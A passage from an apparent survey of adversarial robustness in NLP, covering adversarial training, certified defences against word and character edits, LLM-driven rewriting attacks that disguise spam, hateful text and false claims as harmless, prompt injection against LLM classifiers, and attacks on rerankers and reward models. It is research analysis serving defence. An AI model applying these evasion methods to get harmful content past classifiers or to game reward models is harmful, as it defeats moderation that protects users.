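Training on embedding noise lowered the attack's success rate, but training on HotFlip edits lowered it by almost three times as much. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that real adversarial examples are more effective for training than noise added to embeddings. However, the test attack was also HotFlip, so the gap might have been smaller against an attack that none of the models had trained on. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not test whether training on HotFlip edits protects a model against embedding noise.

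The black-box edits were real misspellings, yet they helped less than embedding noise that doesn't correspond to any text. Following the gradient seems to have mattered more here than using real text.

Even the model trained on HotFlip edits failed on more than two thirds of the texts. To save time during training, Ebrahimi and colleagues computed one gradient per text and flipped 20% of its characters at once. The test attack was stronger because it used beam search and recomputed the gradient after each flip.

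Later methods search more thoroughly for harmful shifts. Wang and Lin tested three of them, PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT, with an L2 limit on the shifts. The P in PGD stands for "projected", which here means pulling a point back inside the limit, not replacing it with a real word. The table shows accuracy on film-review sentences under attack by TextFooler. Before the attack, all the models scored between 85% and 92%.

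| Training | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.94% | 6.75% | 9.94% |
| PGD | 12.85% | 6.29% | 5.35% |
| FreeLB | 6.66% | 5.53% | 8.63% |
| TAVAT | 8.26% | 6.19% | 10.60% |

All three methods helped BERT a little, but none helped RoBERTa, and two made DeBERTa easier to attack. Results were somewhat better against TextBugger, which can also misspell words, with BERT's accuracy rising from 22.80% to between 28.71% and 35.46%. Across three datasets, these methods took 2.2 to 10.2 times as long as ordinary training.

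Wang and Lin note that researchers often attribute such weak results to the embedding shifts, which may not resemble real adversarial texts. Some methods therefore restrict the shifts to the region spanned by a word's synonyms. This brings training closer to real word replacements, but requires a list of synonyms in advance and may not help against an attacker who uses other words.

### Continuous and discrete training of chat models

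Even when developers train a chat model to refuse harmful requests, an attacker may reword a request until the model complies. Generating these rewordings at every training step often takes too much computation, as *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so many researchers train on continuous shifts of the embeddings instead.

According to *MixAT* (2025), training only on continuous perturbations defends well against those perturbations but not against discrete attacks such as paraphrased requests. This is plausible because the perturbed embeddings all lie within an L2 ball around the original request's embeddings, whereas a paraphrase can use entirely different words. A paraphrase may also have a different number of tokens, which leaves the L2 distance undefined.

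*MixAT* combines the two kinds of training by rewriting the request and then shifting the embeddings of the rewritten version. This centres the L2 ball on a text that is already an attack, and most of the search can still use gradient steps, which take little compute. A variant called DualAT trains on rewritten requests and on originals with shifted embeddings, without shifting the rewritten ones.

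*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* describes MixAT as an improvement on continuous training that takes a similar time to run. The paper's own method, WARDEN, gives more weight to the hardest training examples but generates the continuous shifts the same way as before. It therefore changes how the model learns from the shifted examples, but not which kinds of attack they represent.

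The paper also cites a 2025 result by Fu and colleagues on adversarial suffixes, which are strings added to the end of a request. Training on suffixes of one length protected models against quadratically longer ones. This is encouraging, but transferring robustness between lengths of the same kind of attack is easier than transferring it from shifted embeddings to paraphrases.

### A box around the synonyms

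A model that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one. Certified defences instead prove that the predicted label stays the same for every text in a defined set. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, did this for an attacker who may replace any number of words with synonyms from a fixed list. The median IMDB review has 10^31 permitted versions, so testing them all is impossible.

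Their proof relies on the geometry of an L-infinity limit, under which the permitted points form a box. Jia and colleagues draw the smallest box that contains the embeddings of a word and all its synonyms. In coordinate j, the box extends from

lⱼ = the smallest φ(w)ⱼ to uⱼ = the largest φ(w)ⱼ,

where φ(w) is the embedding of w, and w ranges over the original word and its synonyms. Unlike the usual box for images, this one can have sides of different lengths and need not be centred on the original.

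For example, a word at (0, 0) might have synonyms at (1, 0.2) and (−0.3, 0.8). The box runs from −0.3 to 1 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 0.8 in the second. The table shows the scores that two simple classifiers give to four points in this box. A score above zero means "positive".

| Point | 1.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 1.5 − x₁ − 0.5x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Original word (0, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Synonym (1, 0.2) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
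| Synonym (−0.3, 0.8) | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Corner (1, 0.8), not a word | −0.3 | 0.1 |

The first classifier labels all three words positive, so no permitted replacement can change its label. The proof still fails because it must cover the whole box, and the score at the corner is negative. The proof succeeds for the second classifier because its lowest score in the box, which is at the corner, is positive.

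Jia and colleagues use interval bound propagation for neural networks. It takes the range of each input coordinate and calculates the lowest and highest value each unit in the next layer could have, then repeats this for every layer up to the output. The calculation treats the ranges as independent, so it may combine values that no real text could produce together. The ranges tend to become too wide, especially in recurrent networks, which have long chains of calculations.

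Training can reduce this problem. Jia and colleagues train the model to lower the upper limit on its loss, which favours classifiers like the second one in the table. Their model also transforms the embeddings before drawing the boxes, so that the boxes fit the words more closely. Without this step, they certified at most 52.2% of the reviews in their development set.

| Training of a convolutional network | Correct under a genetic attack | Certified |
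|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly chosen synonyms | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The attack may miss some successful replacements and the proof may fail for some robust reviews, so the true share lies between the two numbers. For the model trained with interval bounds, they differ by less than one percentage point. This training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

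The guarantee covers only the listed synonyms, at most eight per word, and not misspellings or insertions. A simpler defence would give neighbouring words the same embedding, but Jia and colleagues found that chains of neighbours would then merge 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the dictionary, including "good" and "bad".

*SAFER* (2020) randomly replaces words with synonyms many times and derives a guarantee from the statistics of the model's answers, without using boxes. It needs only queries, so it works with any model. It certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews for BERT, which the interval methods of the time could not handle. The figure may be higher largely because BERT is more accurate, and the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

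### S-GBT: limiting slopes and curvature

A recent method limits how quickly the model's output can change. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, calculate two sets of limits for a network. Mⱼ is the steepest possible slope of an output with respect to input coordinate j. Tⱼₖ is the largest possible curvature, meaning how fast the slope for j can change as coordinate k changes. If a replacement moves the coordinates by δ, the output changes by at most

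Σ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

For the word in the example above, the first coordinate can move by at most 1 and the second by at most 0.8. Suppose M is (0.4, 0.3) and every entry of T is 0.2. The slopes contribute 0.4 + 0.24 = 0.64 and the curvature contributes 0.324, so the output can change by at most 0.964 and a score of 1 would be safe.

However, the curvature term does not strengthen this guarantee. M already limits the slope everywhere in the input region, so by the mean value theorem the output can change by at most 0.64, and adding 0.324 only loosens that limit. Any benefit from the curvature limits must therefore come from training, where Bouri and colleagues penalise large values of both M and T to make the model smoother.

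They report "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% for a convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions sorted into ten topics. This figure is the model's accuracy under an attack called PSO, not the share of texts for which robustness was proved. PSO and the other two test attacks also take replacement words from sources other than the synonym sets in the theory, so they may use words the guarantee does not cover.

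Bouri and colleagues report attacking only texts that the model had originally classified correctly. Multiplying the share of these that it still classifies correctly under attack by its accuracy on unaltered texts estimates the share of all texts it would get right under attack. The table compares S-GBT with GBM, an earlier method that limits only the slopes.

| Convolutional network | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Accuracy under PSO | Product |
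|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, GBM | 90.2% | 84.3% | 76.0% |
| IMDB, S-GBT | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| Yahoo, GBM | 72.8% | 67.3% | 49.0% |
| Yahoo, S-GBT | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |

On this estimate, S-GBT's lead on Yahoo shrinks from 23.4 percentage points to about 8, and it falls behind GBM on IMDB. S-GBT did better with a recurrent network, whose accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews dropped only from 89.6% to 88.4%.

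The comparison may be even less favourable to S-GBT. Bouri and colleagues list 76.0% accuracy under a genetic attack on IMDB for a convolutional network trained with interval bounds. This is close to the 75.0% that Jia and colleagues measured over all reviews, including those the model misclassified before the attack. If the GBM figures also cover all texts, GBM's 67.3% on Yahoo should be compared with 57.4% for S-GBT, and GBM would be ahead.

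S-GBT also assumes that the text keeps its length. Bouri and colleagues leave word deletions to future work.

### Guarantees counted in edits

Insertions and deletions are difficult for box methods because they change the number of vectors in a text. Substitutions are also a problem if an attacker may replace any character with any other, because the box at each position must contain the embeddings of the whole alphabet. Together, the boxes cover every text of that length, and no useful classifier gives all of those texts the same label.

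Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, instead limit how much a single edit can affect the output. Let g be the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. If one edit can change this margin by at most G, then up to g/G edits, rounded down, cannot change the label. For example, if g = 2.7 and G = 1, two edits cannot change it.

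G is a Lipschitz constant, the most an output can change per unit of distance between inputs. As *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes, the usual definition relies on distances between vectors of real numbers and does not apply directly to text. The new method, LipsLev, therefore needs a distance that works for both strings and the sequences of vectors inside the network.

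It uses the ERP distance, which is the smallest total size of the edits that turn one sequence of vectors into another. Replacing a vector adds the distance between the old and new vectors, and inserting or deleting one adds its length. For one-hot vectors measured by L-infinity, every edit adds 1, so the result is the Levenshtein distance.

Suppose an alphabet has two letters with embeddings (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8). Under L2, inserting or deleting a letter counts as a change of at most 0.8, and replacing one letter with the other counts as a change of 1. One edit therefore changes the embedding layer's output by at most 1. LipsLev calculates a similar limit for each later layer and multiplies the limits to get G. During training, it divides each layer's output by that layer's limit, which keeps G at or below 1.

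On AG's News, a network trained this way classified 74.80% of unaltered texts correctly. The table shows its accuracy under Charmer, the character attack described earlier, and the share of texts that LipsLev could certify.

| Edits allowed | Correct under Charmer | Certified by LipsLev |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.20% | 38.80% |
| 2 | 46.47% | 13.93% |

The researchers also tested every possible single edit and found that 62.07% of the texts withstood all of them. Charmer had therefore found almost every weakness, while LipsLev failed to certify more than a third of the safe texts. But the exhaustive test took an average of 29 seconds, compared with about 0.01 seconds for LipsLev. Two edits produce too many possible texts for an exhaustive test to be practical, so we know only that the true share is between 13.93% and 46.47%.

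LipsLev did much better on long articles labelled real or fake. It certified 75.33% of them against two edits, and 79.33% withstood Charmer, though the test used only 50 articles. A single character probably matters less in a long text. On AG's News and film-review sentences, the texts that LipsLev certified were also longer on average than the ones it failed to certify.

These guarantees greatly reduce accuracy. On film-review sentences, comparable networks reached 86% to 89% accuracy with ordinary training but had no certified texts. With LipsLev's limits, their accuracy was 63% to 67%, while always guessing the same class would score 55.7%.

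LipsLev currently works only for convolutional networks. Transformers such as BERT usually take word pieces as input, and LipsLev has no bound on how much one edit can change those pieces. The standard transformer also has no finite Lipschitz constant, so researchers would have to modify it or calculate a separate bound around each text.

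## Attacks in which a language model rewrites or adds text

The guarantees in the previous section cover replacing words with listed synonyms or editing a few characters. A language model that rewrites a whole message can exceed both limits. A rewrite meant to keep the meaning can still reorder clauses, merge sentences and change most of the words.

Earlier attacks first choose which words to change and then how to change them. A rewriting model does both at once, so the attack needs no ranked list of words or separate editing rule. It may also need fewer queries, because the model has already learned some of what makes a message look like spam.

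### Two ways to automate the rewriting

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, attacked classifiers that are themselves general-purpose language models. Such a classifier receives a description of the task and a text, and replies with a label. Their first attack, Dynamic Deceptor, divides the work into roles:

| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Target | Labels the text |
| Reasoner | Explains why the text might have received that label |
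| Planner | Turns the explanation into advice for rewriting this particular text |
| Writer | Produces the new version |
| Similarity checker | Scores how close the two versions are in meaning, from 1 to 10 |

The attack succeeds when the target's label is wrong and the similarity score reaches a threshold. Otherwise, the planner receives the score and a new explanation, and the writer tries again, for up to eight rounds.

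The reasoner is the closest equivalent to the word-selection step in older attacks. For example, its explanation might include "free offer" as a sign of spam. But the explanation is generated text, and the attack never tests whether the phrases in it caused the label.

The second attack, Static Deceptor, has no reasoner or planner. The writer gets the same general instructions for every text, and its only feedback is whether the label changed and whether the similarity was high enough.

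Both attacks need only label access. They send the target about one query per round, far fewer than the 50 to 1,000 that LBA was allowed. The attacker also has to call the other models, which with GPT-4o costs about $0.07 per text for the dynamic version and $0.015 for the static one.

The main experiments used one model for every role, including the target, so the attacker had to know which model it was attacking. A further test used GPT-4o as the attacker and Llama-3-70B as the target.

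### Success rates and what they include

The attacks were meant to make spam, hateful tweets and toxic comments look harmless, and false political statements look true. Sultana and colleagues attacked only texts that the target had labelled correctly. The table gives the success rates.

| Texts | Llama, dynamic | Llama, static | GPT-4o, dynamic | GPT-4o, static | GPT-4o attacking Llama, dynamic |
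|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 63.5% | 74.0% | 51.5% | 25.3% | 53.1% |
| Other spam | 61.3% | 75.4% | 47.4% | 44.1% | 47.8% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 98.9% | 89.7% | 96.8% | 92.0% | 93.1% |
| Toxic comments | 86.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 53.0% |
| False statements | 100% | 100% | 65.5% | 63.1% | 60.9% |

On GPT-4o, the reasoner and planner made a large difference only for spam text messages. On Llama, the static attack did better on spam, but many of its rewrites were short fragments of the original that Llama's similarity checker still scored highly. When GPT-4o did the writing and checking instead, success on false statements fell from 100% to 60.9%, so lenient checking may explain part of Llama's high rates.

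In PromptAttack, an earlier method, a language model follows fixed strategies such as adding typos or replacing words with synonyms. The method succeeded on at most 1.15% of the texts in any test. Sultana and colleagues conclude that current models resist such unguided changes. Their own attacks also had up to eight rounds of feedback, which probably helped.

Some of the successes may not be adversarial examples, because the rewrite may have changed the correct label. In one published case, the attack replaces a sexist insult in a tweet with "this person". The tweet still rates someone on a scale of 1 to 10, but it may no longer be hateful or offensive. In another, the claim that a congressman "is responsible for" a loan guarantee becomes the claim that he "supported" it, which could be true even if the first claim is false. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that many rewrites were less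 aggressive than the originals.

Successful rewrites from the dynamic attack also fooled other classifiers 68.5% to 100% of the time, and the rate was 100% for hateful tweets. But if a rewrite has lost its hateful content, every accurate classifier will label it harmless. A high transfer rate could therefore mean that the attack is strong or that it has changed the correct label.

Spam is a somewhat better test, because an attack can change a message's wording and even its story and the message will still be spam. In one example, an "important customer service announcement" with a phone number becomes a notice about billing changes that gives the same number. But the attacks often replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders. Sultana and colleagues note that a spammer could put the details back, but the filter might then recognise the message.

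### How many edits a paraphrase takes

Edit distance is a poor guide to whether a rewrite keeps its meaning. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, discusses two headlines that human annotators rated 0.96 out of 1 for similarity:

- Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity
- Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity

Turning the first headline into the second takes three word edits: replacing "DNA" with "study", replacing "help" with "boost", and inserting "against". Three is the minimum because the second headline has three words that the first lacks, and each edit can add only one. Adding "not" after "may" takes one edit and reverses the claim.

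A paraphrase can also change most of a text. Dubrovsky and colleagues had a model reword exam questions, and "Large triplet repeat expansions can be detected by" became "How can large triplet repeat expansions be identified?" Ignoring capitals and punctuation, rewording this eight-word question takes at least five word edits: inserting "how" and "can" at the start, deleting the later "can", replacing "detected" with "identified", and deleting "by". Changing "can" to "cannot" in the original takes only one edit but reverses the question's meaning.

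| Change | Word-level edit distance | Effect on meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Headline paraphrased | 3 | Almost none |
| Headline negated | 1 | Reversed |
| Exam question paraphrased | 5 | Almost none |
| "Can" changed to "cannot" | 1 | Reversed |

Any limit that allows these paraphrases also allows the negations.

Edit distance can still show how much the wording has changed. The *perturber* library (Tran, 2026), which offers 68 kinds of text change, pairs it with a language model that judges whether two texts mean the same. In a test on only six source texts, the library's model-written rewrites had a median edit distance of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge still generally accepted them. Without the distance, a high acceptance rate might only mean that the texts had barely changed.

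### Embeddings, entailment tests and human raters

Embedding similarity allows for changes in wording, but it has trouble with negation. Cao used nine embedding models to compare the original headline with its paraphrase and its negation. Eight rated the negation as more similar to the original, and the ninth rated the two equally. One model's cosine similarity was 0.82 for the paraphrase and 0.94 for the negation, so any minimum similarity that accepted the paraphrase would also accept the negation.

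The problem is not limited to the headlines. Among pairs that people rated at least 0.8 for similarity, the embeddings placed the original closer to its paraphrase than to its negation only 77.25% of the time. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces the problem to learning from context, which also gives antonyms such as "good" and "bad" similar embeddings. A sentence and its negation share almost all their words.

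Sultana and colleagues found the same weakness with two sentences, one calling a project a complete success and the other a complete failure. The Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler also uses, scored their similarity at 0.82, but scored the spam message and its billing version at only 0.29. GPT-4o, used as a judge, gave the success and failure sentences 1 out of 10.

Another option is an entailment test, which accepts a rewrite only if the original and the rewrite each follow from the other. *D-Judge* (2026) compared such a test with embedding similarity on 100 rewritten chatbot responses that people had also judged. The entailment test matched the human judgements more often, and people agreed with 90.0% of its acceptances. The raters were asked whether the two responses gave the same amount of actionable information, which is a narrower question than whether they meant the same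 thing.

People can also judge the texts directly. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) describes an attack that rewords a paper's abstract to raise the score it gets from a language model acting as reviewer. Human raters scored how well the rewrites preserved meaning, from 0 to 2. The attack's rewrites scored about as well as ordinary paraphrases, while those from an existing attack with no explicit constraint on meaning did not preserve it. Ordinary paraphrases are a useful baseline because raters may mark them down too. But people are too slow and expensive to check every round of an automated attack, so researchers usually have them rate a sample afterwards.

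### When the judge is wrong too

A judging model can handle negation and extensive rewording, but an attack can exploit its mistakes. Dynamic Deceptor's success rate does not distinguish between cases where the target model gets a faithful rewrite wrong and cases where the judge fails to detect a change in meaning.

The similarity threshold also affects the success rate. Llama rated texts as either different (1 or 2) or similar (6 or more), with no scores in between. Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 reduced the dynamic attack's success rate on spam text messages from 62.9% to 40.6%. With GPT-4o, the success rate changed by no more than about 11 percentage points on any dataset.

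Using the same model in several roles can make the measured success rate too high or too low. If the writer adds an invented fact and the judge fails to detect it, the attack wrongly counts the rewrite as a success. But if the target and the judge make the same mistake, the attack may discard a real adversarial example. For example, if a rewrite turns an insult into sarcastic praise and neither model detects the sarcasm, the target will wrongly label the text harmless, but the judge will also classify its meaning as changed, so the attack will reject it.

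Shared errors are a more direct problem when a language model judges whether answers are correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because the judges accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. The effect was strongest when the judge and the other model came from the same provider or family. In a robustness test, a judge that shares the target model's errors would miss some successful attacks.

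Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judging models. If every pair had that correlation, the usual formula for the number of independent judges they are worth would give

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5,

which matches the paper's estimate. The overlap was even greater among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring it on a small set of examples with trusted answers.

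### Rewording a test to hurt one model

Dubrovsky and colleagues wanted to change MMLU questions so that one model would fail while two reference models still answered correctly. If the reference models still answer correctly, the question has probably kept its meaning, although they may also get the answer from the options or from memory.

Their main measure of selectivity is how much more the edits lower the target's accuracy than that of the reference models, and they count an attack as selective if the difference is over 0.10. They call the setting white-box, but the word and character attacks use only the model's probabilities for the four answers, which is score access.

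The researchers also ran BAE and DeepWordBug with a rule that rejected any edit that made a reference model fail. Under this rule, BAE lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 0.59 to 0.46, while Qwen2-7B stayed at 0.74 and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.69 to 0.71. In another test, the small Qwen2-1.5B scored higher than Qwen2-7B (0.62 against 0.58), although it had scored lower on the original questions (0.58 against 0.74).

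The search used the reference models throughout, so their stable scores do not show that other models would be unaffected. Several of the largest reported drops are differences between a baseline on all 285 questions and accuracy on the college chemistry questions alone, so they are weak evidence of the attack's effect.

In the paraphrase attack, a model wrote five versions of each question, and the researchers kept those that best separated the target from the reference models. This lowered the target's accuracy from 0.81 to 0.75. The researchers then trained the paraphrasing model to produce paraphrases more like its successful ones.

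| Model | Original questions | After two rounds of preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Target (Qwen2.5-7B) | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The target lost 0.08 more than Mistral and 0.05 more than Llama, both below the 0.10 standard for the word and character attacks. A third round brought the target down to 0.71. (The paper's appendix names a different target, Qwen3-8B.) Some of the loss may come from selection alone. If a model's answers vary a little with wording, picking its worst result from several versions will lower its score even if no version exploits a particular weakness.

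The researchers also reversed the goal, using paraphrases to favour the target. This raised its accuracy from 0.81 to 0.86, but Llama's fell by as much as 0.21 during training.

### Adding text to a passage

An attacker can also add text without changing the original, as the Good Word attack did with spam. The edit distance is then the number of words added, so adding a 25-word sentence counts as 25 edits even though every original word remains.

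The added text may be an instruction to the model, an attack called prompt injection. In tests by Sultana and colleagues, one such attack succeeded on at most 5.8% of texts against GPT-4o but on 38% to 100% against Llama-3-70B, depending on the dataset. They attribute the difference to GPT-4o's training to prioritize the operator's instructions over those in the text it reads. A detector based on a language model caught all the injections they tested but missed at least 92% of the rewrites.

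Tamber and colleagues studied additions that give no instructions. Their targets assign scores to texts instead of sorting them into classes. Besides retrievers and the reward models that score chatbots' answers, they include rerankers, which read a search query and a passage together. The researchers tested three kinds of attack, each with its own definition of success:

| Attack | Starting text | Success |
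|---|---|---|
| Editing characters or words | Irrelevant passage or rejected answer | The passage ranks first, or the answer outscores the preferred one |
| Adding an unrelated sentence | Relevant passage or preferred answer | The score rises at all |
| Adding the search query | Irrelevant passage | The passage ranks first |

These definitions don't require the text to keep its full meaning. An unrelated sentence shouldn't make a passage more relevant or an answer better, so any rise in the score from adding one is an error. But a tiny rise may not affect the ranking, so success rates for added sentences are not comparable with those for edits.

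Edits are harder to judge because enough of them can change what a passage is about. In one example, 113 word replacements turned half of a passage about trees into text about coffee. The passage then ranked first for a question about caffeine, although it still didn't answer the question.

Before any defensive training, adding a sentence raised the score in 31.2% of tests on retrievers, 21.1% on rerankers and 2.3% on reward models. Adding the query put an irrelevant passage first in 4.3% of tests on retrievers and 3.1% on rerankers. Reward models have no search query, so that attack does not apply to them.

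Tamber and colleagues then trained the models against different kinds of change. The table shows how often an added sentence raised the score and how many HotFlip edits an attack needed on average. Failed HotFlip attacks count as 512 edits, the maximum allowed.

| Training | Rerankers: added sentence | Rerankers: edits needed | Reward models: added sentence | Reward models: edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
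| Ordinary | 21.1% | 62 | 2.33% | 94 |
| Simple character and word edits | 23.0% | 106 | 1.79% | 176 |
| HotFlip edits | 21.8% | 178 | 2.04% | 258 |
| Shifted embeddings | 20.1% | 76 | 1.99% | 123 |
| Added text | 0.20% | 52 | 0.03% | 142 |
| Paraphrases | 21.1% | 55 | 2.23% | 118 |
| Combined, without paraphrases | 0.32% | 151 | 0.03% | 272 |

Training on simple edits made HotFlip attacks harder, but training on edits or shifted embeddings gave little protection against added sentences. Training on added text nearly eliminated the weakness to added sentences in rerankers and reward models. It also made reward models harder to attack with edits, but made rerankers slightly easier to attack that way. Against retrievers trained on added text, added sentences still succeeded 10.2% of the time.

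Training on several attacks together gave the broadest protection, though training on a single attack sometimes worked better against that attack. In a separate test of reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, attacks that added sentences succeeded more often as model size increased.

Training on paraphrases helped little, so Tamber and colleagues left it out of the combination. It taught the models to give similar scores to differently worded versions of the same text, but none of the tested attacks paraphrased text. Training on paraphrases might still help against attacks like Dynamic Deceptor.

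## Experiments that change one choice and hold the others fixed

Ranking attacks by their published success rates would be misleading. Most of these rates come from papers that each introduced a new attack, and the papers used different texts and target models. A new attack also often combines a new search method with a new set of allowed edits. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives TextFooler as an example. Its creators compared it with the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, but TextFooler filtered its texts with the Universal Sentence Encoder, while the genetic attack used a language model. The difference in success could come from the search, the filter or both.

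Another 2019 paper claimed that its search was better than the genetic attack's, but it did not require edits to preserve meaning. Without that constraint, an attack has more texts to choose from, so it may succeed more often even if its search is worse.

### Dividing attacks into components

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, divide every attack into four components. Here is how they classify two familiar attacks:

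| Component | Function | DeepWordBug | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Defines success | Any wrong class, or a chosen one | Any wrong class |
| Constraints | Reject unsuitable texts | Edit distance | Similarity of words and sentences, same part of speech |
| Transformation | Proposes edits | Inserting, deleting, swapping or substituting characters | Synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings |
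| Search | Decides which edits to try and keep | Greedy, in order of word importance | Greedy, in order of word importance |

The two attacks look different but use the same kind of search. In the table by Gao and colleagues, "distance" corresponds to a constraint and "modification" to a transformation, while word selection is part of the search. The access an attack requires depends on its components, so access is not a separate component. HotFlip, for example, requires white-box access because its transformation uses gradients.

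The TextAttack library can run 16 published attacks on the same model and texts. In one test, an LSTM classified 77.30% of film-review sentences correctly before any attack. Its accuracy fell to 2.23% under TextFooler and 23.46% under DeepWordBug, but only to 64.57% under the library's word-level version of HotFlip. HotFlip was the only one of the three with access to gradients. Its weak result probably reflects its strict constraints, which include a limit on the number of words changed, but comparing whole attacks can't confirm this.

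Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) organise their survey, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, by the same four components. They argue that classifying whole attacks exaggerates the differences between them, because a trivial modification can move an attack into another category. TextBugger is hard to classify as a whole. Huq and Pervin list it as a character-level attack that is both white-box and black-box, although one of its five edits replaces whole words.

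The survey covers only attacks that edit individual tokens. Attacks that train a model to generate the altered text are harder to separate into components.

### Ten ways to search the same set of texts

Yoo and colleagues used TextAttack to vary the search method while keeping the target model, texts and allowed edits the same. They attacked BERT on 1,000 Yelp reviews, 500 film-review sentences and 1,000 SNLI pairs. They also attacked an LSTM on the Yelp and film-review texts.

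They repeated the tests with three sources of synonyms, each with its own constraints. The first was the counter-fitted embeddings that TextFooler uses. The others were HowNet, a database that breaks words down into basic units of meaning, and WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English words.

If a text has W words and each has T possible substitutes, every word has T + 1 options, including staying the same. The number of altered texts is therefore

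(T + 1)^W − 1,

where the 1 is the unchanged text. For the two-word text "great film", with two substitutes for each word, there are 3² − 1 = 8 altered texts. For ten words with five substitutes each, there are 60,466,175. Constraints rule out some of these, but usually leave far too many to test.

The methods for searching them were:

- **Ranking.** The attack ranks the words once and then replaces them in that order, choosing the most damaging substitute each time. The ranking can be random or depend on the size of the gradient, the effect of deleting the word, or the effect of replacing it with an unknown token. A method called PWWS multiplies the unknown-token effect by the effect of the word's best substitute.
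- **Greedy search.** At each step, the attack tries every substitute for every word and keeps the best resulting text.
- **Beam search.** This works like greedy search but keeps the best four or eight texts at each step.
- **Genetic search.** The attack alters and mixes a population of 60 texts for up to 20 rounds.
- **Particle swarm optimisation (PSO).** This also uses 60 texts and up to 20 rounds. It mixes each text with the best version of it so far and with the best text in the whole population.

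Suppose a text has 20 words with five substitutes each. Unknown-token ranking takes 20 queries to rank the words and at most 100 to test the substitutes, for a maximum of 120. Greedy search may take 100 queries for the first replacement, 95 for the second and so on, up to 1,050 in total. For a text twice as long, the maximum doubles to 240 for ranking but rises to 4,100 for greedy search.

The table shows success rates for BERT on Yelp, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

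| Search method | Embedding synonyms | HowNet synonyms | WordNet synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |
| Gradient ranking | 33.2% (55) | 77.6% (189) | 53.7% (94) |
| Unknown-token ranking | 33.2% (187) | 92.3% (344) | 55.3% (232) |
| Deletion ranking | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
| PWWS ranking | 35.3% (259) | 95.1% (1,300) | 58.2% (395) |
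| Greedy | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Beam, width 4 | 42.0% (2,857) | 95.0% (10,766) | 65.9% (5,033) |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |
| Genetic | 37.6% (5,098) | 89.3% (11,015) | 62.1% (8,257) |
| PSO | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |

With embedding synonyms, beam search of width 8 had a success rate 9.5 percentage points higher than unknown-token ranking, but needed about 30 times as many queries. PSO's success rate was another 4.5 points higher, but it needed nearly four times as many queries as beam search. The genetic search did worse than plain greedy search in all three columns, even though it used several times as many queries.

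The extra queries also helped beam search change fewer words. On the reviews that every method attacked successfully using embedding synonyms, beam search of width 8 changed 3.20% of the words, compared with 6.48% for unknown-token ranking and 8.18% for random order. PSO changed 6.61%, so its higher success rate did not come with smaller changes.

The best method depends on the query limit and the length of the text. On Yelp and the film-review sentences, ranking methods succeeded on many texts within a few queries, but greedy and beam search succeeded on more when allowed enough queries. On SNLI, where the attacked texts are short, ranking the words first often wasted queries. With embedding synonyms, greedy search succeeded on 19.8% of the pairs with an average of 7 queries, while unknown-token ranking succeeded on 19.3% with 22.

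### What gradients cost

Gradient ranking appears to match unknown-token ranking on Yelp with less than a third of the queries (55 instead of 187). Much of this difference comes from the ranking itself. Roth and colleagues point out that unknown-token ranking queries the model once for each word, whereas gradient ranking needs only one forward and one backward pass for the whole text.

Yoo and colleagues do not say whether they count these passes as queries. Random order, which needs no ranking, took 61 queries, so the gradient calculation can't have added many to gradient ranking's total of 55. Even if the calculation took as much compute as several queries, gradient ranking would still take much less than unknown-token ranking.

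Gradient ranking also needs white-box access, so the query counts show how much computation a white-box attacker can save, not how to save queries against an online service.

Unknown-token ranking succeeded at least as often as gradient ranking in 12 of the 15 combinations of model, dataset and synonym source. An attacker who has only scores therefore loses little success by ranking without gradients, but needs more queries. Gradients may help more when the attack also uses them to choose the replacement, as HotFlip does. HotFlip lost most of its success when random numbers replaced the gradient.

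### The allowed edits matter more than the search

Attacks on BERT with Yelp reviews, all using the unknown-token ranking, succeeded 33.2% of the time with embedding synonyms, 55.3% with WordNet and 92.3% with HowNet, a range of 59 percentage points. Changing only the search method changed the success rate by at most 24 points within any column of the table.

The three sets of edits differ in more than their synonyms:

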